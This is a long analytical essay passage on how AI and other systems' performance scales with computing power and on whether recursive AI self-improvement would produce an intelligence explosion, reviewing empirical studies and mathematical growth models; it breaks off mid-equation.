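Elo ratings are a firmer test of capability than impressions are. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power in positions examined per second. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points, or about 74 per doubling. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or about 60 per doubling.

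Because an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, these results are also power laws. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four, so a chess program's strength, in Bradley–Terry terms, grew roughly as the 0.6 power of its computing power.

Both slopes include the effect of better programs as well as faster hardware, because programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single home computer of 1994. Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, noted that chess algorithms had improved exponentially at a rate similar to that of hardware. If algorithmic efficiency doubled with every doubling of hardware, each doubling of their combined effect would add only about 37 points.

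The Go figure is also much less certain than it looks. Computing power explained only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess, and a typical Go program's rating was about 400 points from the fitted line. Changes in method may explain much of the scatter. Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by sampling possible continuations, greatly improved Go programs after its introduction in 2006. Some earlier programs relied so heavily on hand-written knowledge that faster processors hardly helped them.

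Experiments that keep the method fixed avoid this problem. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises two studies of programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learns a game only by playing against itself. Jones trained such programs to play Hex and found that their ratings rose with the logarithm of training computation, by the same amount per doubling on every board size. Neumann and Gros found a similar relation in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones also found a predictable trade-off between training and inference, so a developer could use less computation for one by using more for the other.

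These are the best cases for the logarithmic rule, but they involve narrow games with clear winners, and perfect play limits how high the ratings can go.

### Weather, proteins and oil wells

Thompson and colleagues also studied weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a logarithmic curve and a power law. The table gives the gain per doubling of computing power on the logarithmic fit, the share of variation each curve explained, and the exponent of the power law.

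| Field | Gain per doubling | Logarithm explains | Power law explains | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 73 Elo points | 88% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Go | 74 Elo points | 49% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 0.10 °F less error | 94% | 92% | 0.04 |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 0.09 °F less error | 73% | 73% | 0.02 |
| Protein structure (score out of 100) | 2.0 points | 87% | 88% | 0.04 |
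| Successful oil wells (BP) | 13 percentage points | 85% | 78% | 0.11 |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power, as in a logarithmic curve. Their fits give little reason to prefer that curve to a power law. The logarithm fits better for chess and oil, the power law fits better for Go, and the two fit about equally well for the rest. The percentages in the two columns are only roughly comparable, because one column refers to performance and the other to its logarithm. With exponents this small, the two curves are nearly identical over the range of the data.

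The exponent of 0.05 for chess is far below the 0.6 for playing strength because it comes from taking the logarithm of the Elo rating, which is already a logarithm of playing strength.

The logarithmic and power-law curves separate when extended far enough. The average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. On the logarithmic fit, each further tenfold increase in computing power would remove another third of a degree. The error would reach zero after about nine such increases and then become negative, which is impossible. On the power-law fit, the error after nine increases would still be about 1.4 °F. Even that may be too optimistic, because small errors in the initial measurements of the atmosphere grow as the forecast runs.

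Two of the data sets are weak. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers on protein structure but could extract computing figures for only five models, including AlphaFold 2, which also introduced a new method. For oil, they planned to compare four companies but had usable data only for BP. The BP figure also depends on removing a steep time trend, because the success rate at a given level of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out.

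Computing power and performance both rise over time, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers test the effect directly. The American weather service, for example, can let a forecast program run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not show that the historical slope measures how much it helps, because that slope also includes the effect of decades of better software.

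### Scaling laws for pretraining

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its error, or loss, is higher the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The usual scaling law is

error = E + aC^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training, E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and aC^(−b) is the reducible error. The exponent b says how fast the reducible error falls.

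If b = 0.05, doubling C multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the reducible error requires 2^(−0.05n) = 1/2, where n is the number of doublings, so n = 1/0.05 = 20. Twenty doublings multiply the computing power by 1,048,576. The table uses an invented model with a floor of 1.5 and a reducible error that starts at 1.

| Computing power | Reducible error | Total error |
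|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.21 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 trillion | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The first millionfold increase in computing power lowers the total error by 20%, and the second removes half as much error as the first. These results depend heavily on the exponent b. Halving the reducible error takes about a thousand times the computing power with an exponent of 0.1, and about ten times with 0.3. If computing power doubled every six months, the reducible error would halve every ten years with an exponent of 0.05.

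This law supports Altman's claim only on some definitions of intelligence. If intelligence means the number of times a model has halved its reducible error, each doubling of computing power adds 0.05, so intelligence follows an exact logarithmic curve. If it means one divided by the reducible error, intelligence follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05. If it means the total error removed, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the gains shrink towards zero as the error approaches its floor. The three curves are hard to distinguish over one or two tenfold increases in computing power.

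Studies led by Jared Kaplan in 2020 and Jordan Hoffmann in 2022 made such laws a standard tool for planning training runs. The constants they fitted are specific to the models and data of the time, but the power-law form is still in use. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the usual choice for pretraining. The 2026 study of neural scaling laws discussed at the start found it far more accurate than an exponential approach to a limit. The evidence therefore favours a power law with a floor for pretraining error, although low error in predicting the next word does not guarantee success at a task.

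### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. According to Khatri and colleagues, the computing used at this stage rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, used 100,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pretraining computation.

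Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on finding out how the results depend on the amount of training. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

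(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/M)^B

The left side, the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, follows an exact power law in computing power. B was about 1.7 in the longest run, so each doubling of computing power multiplied this ratio by 3.2. Starting from the halfway point, one doubling takes the model to 76% of the possible gain, a second to 91% and a third to 97%.

That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 processor-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first half, leaving out the earliest 1,500 hours, and compared the forecasts with the second half. The S-curve predicted that the success rate would level off at 64.5%, and it levelled off near 65%. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted 100%. When the fit began at 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's did not change.

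This is good evidence for the S-curve, but weaker evidence against the power law than it seems. When C is much larger than M, the S-curve turns into A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, which is a power-law approach to the ceiling A. The two curves differ early in the run, and a power law fitted to early data gets the ceiling wrong. The successful forecast also covered only one doubling. For a larger model, Khatri and colleagues extended the curve from 16,000 hours to 45,000, about one and a half doublings.

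Other developers use a plain logarithm. Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the logarithm with an S-curve on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithm, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

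Cheng and colleagues explain why both can fit. In their theoretical model, reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to choose a reasoning strategy that works. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the gains must end, but a short stretch in the middle of the curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. A logarithm can fit that stretch accurately without showing where the gains stop. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics, the main subject of the training.

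The ceiling can change even when the task stays the same. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one setup just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Levelling off within one run is therefore weak evidence that the next model will level off at the same score.

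### Many attempts at the same problem

Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make repeated attempts. The o1 charts described at the start show accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Repeated attempts are easier to analyse because each one has the same chance of success.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet earlier researchers had found that failure over a whole set of problems falls as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on 128 mathematics problems. Failure on each problem fell exponentially, but averaging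 over problems of very unequal difficulty produced a power law, just as averaging fast and slow learners can produce a power law of practice.

Suppose the problems' probabilities of being solved on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A single problem with a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9.

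More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for the power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary. A smaller b means that more of the problems are nearly impossible, so extra attempts help less. If even the hardest problem has some minimum chance of success above zero, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential fall.

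A different mix of easy and hard problems produces a different curve. The next table assumes four equally large groups of problems, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
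| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the overall average rises logarithmically, gaining about 24 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Over the full range, it follows an S-curve. Yet every group follows the same exponential law, and the model never changes. A researcher who saw only the last column could easily attribute the curve's shape to the model, when it comes from the make-up of the test.

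Real tests can be even more uneven. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model studied by Cheng and colleagues solved 3.8% of problems per attempt before reinforcement learning. With 1,024 attempts it solved only 34%, though it would have solved practically all of them if every problem had been equally hard. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. On a mathematics contest, the same training raised success on the first attempt but lowered it over 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, so its repeated attempts were more alike. Computing power used for training can therefore reduce the gain from computing power used for inference.

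Schaeffer and colleagues used this analysis to estimate the power law, first estimating the spread of difficulty and then calculating the power law from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the average. The success rates count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a user needs a way to recognise the right one. A proof checker can do this for proofs, and a good enough test suite can do it for programs, but there is no equally reliable check for essays or business plans.

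### Which curve fits, and what test ceilings do to it

The best-supported curve depends on what researchers measure. For pretraining error, it is a power law with a floor. In board games, a logarithm for ratings and a power law for strength are the same fit, so data can't be used to choose between them. For reinforcement learning on a given model, the best-supported curve is an S-curve in the logarithm of computing power, although a logarithm fits as well over short stretches. For repeated attempts, the best curve depends on the mixture of problems. The records for weather, proteins and oil are too short or too noisy to distinguish a logarithm from a weak power law.

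Test ceilings account for part of this variety, because a score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off however fast the underlying ability grows. For example, the rating of the idealised chess program described earlier rose steadily while its expected score followed a logistic curve. Someone who saw only part of that curve would report accelerating gains if it was the early part and stagnation if it was the late part.

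A test's maximum score cannot explain every plateau. The 8-billion-parameter model of Khatri and colleagues levelled off near 65%, so the limit must come from the model, the training method, or problems that are too hard for the model or have faulty answers. Although a plateau near 100% could reflect either the test or the system, one that stays well below 100% despite much more computing power is evidence of a limit for that system.

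Analysts can undo some of the distortion by plotting the odds of success or the error rate instead of the score. But when scores are close to 100%, both measures depend on very few problems. If a model solves 990 out of 1,000 problems and five of the ten it fails have wrong answer keys, a perfect model would still appear to fail those five, and the fitted error curve would level off at 0.5% because of mistakes in the test.

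## The argument that intelligence gets harder to increase

In all the experiments on computing power, people designed the systems and decided how to train them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen if machines took over that work. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, he reasoned, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sceptics reply that intelligence gets harder to increase as it grows. Their argument runs as follows:

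1. Designers find the easiest improvements first.
2. Later improvements therefore cost more work.
3. A more intelligent designer gets more done, but not enough to cover the extra cost.
4. So the growth of intelligence slows down.

The first two steps concern the problem, and the third concerns whoever is working on it. Someone can accept that good ideas keep getting harder to find and still expect progress to speed up, if they think designers will improve faster than the problem gets harder.

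### What the critics claim

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) states the argument in its most general form. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but denied that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He wrote that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then stall, so a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount. He also distinguished skill at a task from the ability to improve that skill. For example, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself.

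That example is dated because, as Ord notes, AI now increasingly helps with AI research. The distinction still matters, because a system can be excellent at many tasks without being good at designing its successor.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that studying a natural system more deeply requires more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as researchers learn more. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen saw three routes to the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake is most convincing for the first route. Language models are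 closer to the third, and their developers did not need a detailed theory of the brain.

François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science. He argues that the rising number of published papers measures the resources science consumes, and that scientific progress itself is not exploding.

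His essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that most of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. For example, a rule that estimates a coin's bias from earlier tosses is useless if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, but it works well on actual biased coins. This seems right, and it means the theorem sets no limit near human ability. The reply doesn't show that further gains in general ability would be easy.

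The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Their prediction requires growth to stay exponential or faster while intelligence rises by several factors of ten, and fast growth often ends sooner. He cites a 1960 model of world population that implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

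Thorstad also quantifies the bottleneck argument. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. That limit still allows a large speedup, since at ten times the present pace a century of research would take ten years.

### A limit, a crawl, or something less than exponential

Critics who say that growth will slow may mean that intelligence has a ceiling, that it has no ceiling but will rise extremely slowly, or that it will rise quickly but not exponentially. Each claim requires different evidence.

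Walsh's example leads to a ceiling. Suppose that a system starts at 1, that its first improvement adds 1/2, and that each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total after n terms is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 − 2^(1−n)

so the system never quite doubles its starting intelligence. This is an exponential approach, because each step closes half of the remaining gap.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that gains can shrink forever and still add up to an unlimited total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... The sum of its first n terms is about ln n + 0.58, so it grows logarithmically, rising by about 0.69 each time n doubles. The table adds a third series, whose gains shrink as one over the square root of n.

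| Terms n | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 5.02 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 5.19 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 7.49 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.000 | 9.79 | 199 |

In all three series, each new term is smaller than the one before, so we cannot tell from diminishing returns alone which of the three conclusions is true.

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but the harmonic series is a poor model of an intelligence explosion. The total first passes 10 at the 12,367th term and 20 at about the 272 millionth. At one improvement a day, reaching those totals would take about 34 years and 746,000 years, respectively. His reply therefore removes the limit on growth but leaves growth very slow. He also suggests that a system's discoveries might grow in importance as the system improves, which would reverse the trend, but he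 gives no evidence that they would.

Walsh's ceiling depends just as heavily on the assumed numbers. If each gain were 1% smaller than the last, instead of 50% smaller, the gains would add up to 100 times the first one. A system that started at 1 and first gained 1/2 would approach 51, so a ceiling can exist and still be far above human intelligence.

The table shows totals by number of improvements, not by year. If the number of improvements made so far doubled every year, the harmonic total would rise in a straight line and the square-root total would eventually grow exponentially, like the logarithmic and power-law curves in the opening example. Only the halving series would still level off. So a critic who wants to rule out rapid growth however fast research goes has to argue for a fairly low ceiling.

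Even a ceiling may depend on the scale, as in Walsh's own series. If the value 2 stood for perfect accuracy, each improvement would halve the error rate, and the system could then complete tasks roughly twice as long, according to the step-accuracy formula.

Growth slower than exponential may also be fast enough to matter. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows linearly by one unit a day does so in less than three years.

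### Do later improvements cost more?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The careless fish in shallow water are the first to be caught, and each later catch takes longer. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They measure research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the research effort behind it.

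Their best-known case is computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up this pace only by greatly increasing its spending and staff.

He cites other researchers who found similar declines in other fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one such drug. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%, so yield growth per dollar fell by nearly half.

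One objection to the chip figure is that it depends on measuring growth in percentages. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, and over the same 43 years, the number of transistors that each unit of research added to a chip rose by a factor of more than 100,000. Economists who want to explain steady exponential growth naturally use percentages, but if we count transistors instead, research became more productive.

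Productivity can also fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Stricter safety rules raise the cost of a drug without making it harder to discover, and a count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. When a field grows eighteen-fold, more of its researchers may duplicate one another's work. People also need longer to learn what is already known. Thorstad grants that AI systems would be better at handling large stocks of knowledge, but insists that easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, whoever works on it.

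He is probably right that later improvements usually take more effort, but for chips the increase was surprisingly small. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. On average, each doubling of the transistor count took only about 14% more research than the previous one.

Suppose that chips had designed their own successors, and that each doubling had made the designers 14% more productive. The doublings would have continued at the same pace with no extra staff. With a 50% gain per doubling, the pace would have quickened. Thorstad rightly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but any gain in the designers' ability compounds over the same cycles.

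Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later applied a similar comparison to AI itself. It accepts that easy improvements to AI software run out, but finds that recent software progress has probably been faster than the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If better software translates into more research, this counts against the claim that better designers cannot make up for harder problems.

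The result is weaker than it looks, because researchers have also had more computing power for their experiments each year. If part of the progress came from the added computing power, counting only people understates the effort, and AI systems limited to a fixed amount of computing power would do worse than the comparison suggests.

Thorstad also points to the physical limits of chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the heat they produce is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These facts are strong evidence that chip technology is approaching its limit. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, which may improve through better software on the same chips.

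### Can better designers make up the difference?

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the opposite of the sceptics' third premise in 2010. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a system 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again.

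The outcome depends heavily on k, the ratio of each generation's percentage gain to the previous generation's. If the first gain is 10% and k is 1, every generation gains 10%, and intelligence rises a thousandfold in about 73 generations. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total gain never reaches 22%. Even if k is 0.9, intelligence never reaches 2.7 times its starting level. If k is above 1, the percentage gain itself keeps rising. Ord shows that intelligence still need not become infinite in a finite time, because that also depends on how long each generation takes.

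Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for MIRI, illustrates both points with the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 each neutron in the Chicago pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not intend the comparison as an argument about AI, but it shows why a small error in estimating k or the time per round could ruin a forecast.

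Chalmers supported his thesis by suggesting that a 10% gain in capacity would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He also pointed to Alan Turing, who seemed only somewhat better at design than an average person, but who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even if the thesis held then, it might fail after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer, and Turing's success could equally mean that his design ability was far above average. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

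These criticisms are fair and leave the proportionality thesis without much support, but they don't establish its opposite. An explosion would require the thesis to hold only for enough rounds to carry AI far beyond people. And the declines in drug and crop research, like the Turing example, come from settings where the product did none of the designing.

Yampolskiy offers a more direct reply to Walsh's distinction between performing a task and improving at it. He argues that a system that surpasses people in every field also surpasses them in AI research. This follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it doesn't help to explain how a system reaches that level. It also doesn't show how much further progress a better researcher could make. Yampolskiy himself calls the distinction probably the strongest of Walsh's objections.

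Yudkowsky also sets out the sceptical case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of work improve a system by log w, and that the system adds this gain to the work it does in the next round. With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908 in the first round, 6.915 in the second and almost the same in the third. If the gain multiplies the work instead, it eventually reaches only about 9.1. If returns are really logarithmic on the scale that matters for research, this kind of feedback hardly helps.

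But this calculation assumes that each system is designed from scratch, while real developers build on the previous one. Another invented example shows how much that matters. In it, the total work needed to design a system is the square of the system's ability, and a team with an ability of 1 does four units of work a year. After a year the team has designed a system with an ability of 2.

That system does eight units of work a year. If it has to design its successor from scratch, the successor's ability is √8, or 2.83. The next systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none passes 4. In doublings of ability, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which is Walsh's series. If each system instead continues from the existing design, the work accumulates. At twice the ability, further progress takes twice as much work, but the system also works twice as fast. Ability then rises by 2 every year, without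 limit.

The problem gets harder at the same rate in both versions, but only one has a ceiling. The other gains a steady 2 units a year, which is linear growth, so neither version is an explosion. A human team working alone on the accumulating design would have done worse, with results growing only as the square root of time.

### The dispute over human evolution

Natural selection raised intelligence from an ape's level to a human's, so the fossil record might show whether each further increase was harder to achieve. Ability grew far more than brain size did. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon.

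Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware for each equal gain. He thinks most of the difference comes from how the brain works rather than from its being four times as large, because natural selection could have enlarged an organ much faster than it produced humans. Comparing brain sizes is therefore weak evidence of what extra hardware would do for a given design.

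His better argument concerns the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. When a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, natural selection can favor either a smaller brain, which frees energy for other uses, or a larger one. If extra thinking had brought little further benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew, which suggests that additional thinking remained beneficial.

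He also argues that the timing of human evolution shows no sign of each improvement taking ten times as long as the last. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. He admits that anyone could choose three fossils to suit the argument, but adds that brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising pace over the whole period.

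A critic can object that competition among early humans came to depend more and more on brains, so stronger selection hid the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

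This result limits how far reproductive advantages, as distinct from gains in intelligence, can have shrunk. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could have made the two diverge. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny improvement in intelligence can bring many more children.

Language is a bigger problem for his interpretation. No one could have reached the Moon alone, and much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from large populations that pass knowledge on. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, larger or better brains would not bring a second gain of that size. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just past the threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one another. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

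The record also provides little evidence about intelligence beyond the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky infers that recent evolution has not selected strongly for bigger brains. Diminishing returns would explain that, but so might the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads.

Natural selection did not get smarter as the brains it produced improved, so the fossils are evidence about how quickly improvements became harder to find. They count against a very steep rise in difficulty, but they do not settle whether a designer's own progress would outpace a gentler one. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to stall early or to break through into very fast growth, and considers anything in between unlikely. In the invented example of accumulating designs, however, a system improves at a constant rate for as long as the assumptions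 hold.

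## Growth when AI improves AI

In the example of accumulating designs, ability rose in a straight line because the designers improved exactly as fast as their problem got harder. If either had changed a little faster, the line would have curved. Many models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then help to build the next, express this balance in one equation:

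dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is capability, and f(A) is the speed at which a system with that capability improves. In the basic version, money, chips and other outside inputs stay constant, so any change in speed comes from the feedback.

### Which speed gives which curve

The first two columns of this table come from a longer one by Ord. The other columns show how long each tenfold gain would take if the gain from 10 to 100 took one year.

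| Speed f(A) | Capability over time | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | log t | over 10³⁹⁰ years | over 10⁴²⁹⁹ years |
| 1/A | √t | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| constant | t | 10 years | 100 years |
| √A | t² | 3.2 years | 10 years |
| A | e^t | 1 year | 1 year |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | 0.58 years | 0.42 years |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | 0.1 years | 0.01 years |

A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to pass every finite level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting capability to infinity. Growth is singular if that integral is finite. With f(A) = A², successive tenfold gains take 1, 0.1, 0.01, … years, which add up to 1.11 years, the date t* in the table. With f(A) = A, every tenfold gain takes a year, so no such date exists.

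Economists usually write the rate at which capability A increases as f(A) = kA^r, where r is the returns exponent. If r is below 1, capability eventually grows as t^(1/(1−r)), which is slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, it grows exponentially, and if r is above 1, it becomes infinite in finite time. This formula cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

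The speed A log A falls in that gap. If B = log A, then dB/dt = B, so the logarithm of capability grows exponentially and capability itself grows doubly exponentially. Each tenfold gain takes less time than the last, but the times still sum to infinity. In the table's units, capability takes two years to grow from 10 to 10⁴ and ten years to grow from 10 to 10¹⁰²⁴.

Ord suggests that this speed could arise if AI researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. If there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. He accepts that only a narrow range of functions produces this speed, since even A^1.001 gives singular growth.

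It would be hard to distinguish growth that leads to a singularity from growth that doesn't by measuring it. At a speed of A^1.25, the second tenfold gain would take 0.56 years, compared with 0.58 for A log A, yet the first curve would become infinite after 2.3 years and the second would stay finite at all times. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of f(A).

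### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the speed of improvement into two parts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the model as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If the system does part of the work, O = aI + b, where b is effort from outside. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially.

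Benthall lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too, so R = cI + d. As I grows, the speed approaches a/c and growth becomes linear. For example, if O = 2I + 1 and R = I + 1, the speed is 1.5 when I is 1, 1.91 when I is 10 and 1.99 when I is 100.

Linear growth depends on recalcitrance rising in proportion to intelligence. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is proportional to I^s, so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I^(1−s). When s is 1/2, intelligence grows as the square of time, and when s is 2, it grows as the square root of time. If recalcitrance fell as intelligence rose (s below 0), intelligence would become infinite in a finite time.

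Benthall expects high recalcitrance because, he argues, intelligence requires prediction, which a system can improve in only four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it can't choose them intelligently without evidence. It can also collect more data, but that requires access to the outside world.

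Benthall makes a good argument that self-modification alone has a ceiling, though he says it is not decisive. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how far current systems are from that ceiling, and AI developers can supply both data and hardware.

### The returns exponent in a model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that separates two causes of diminishing returns:

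dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

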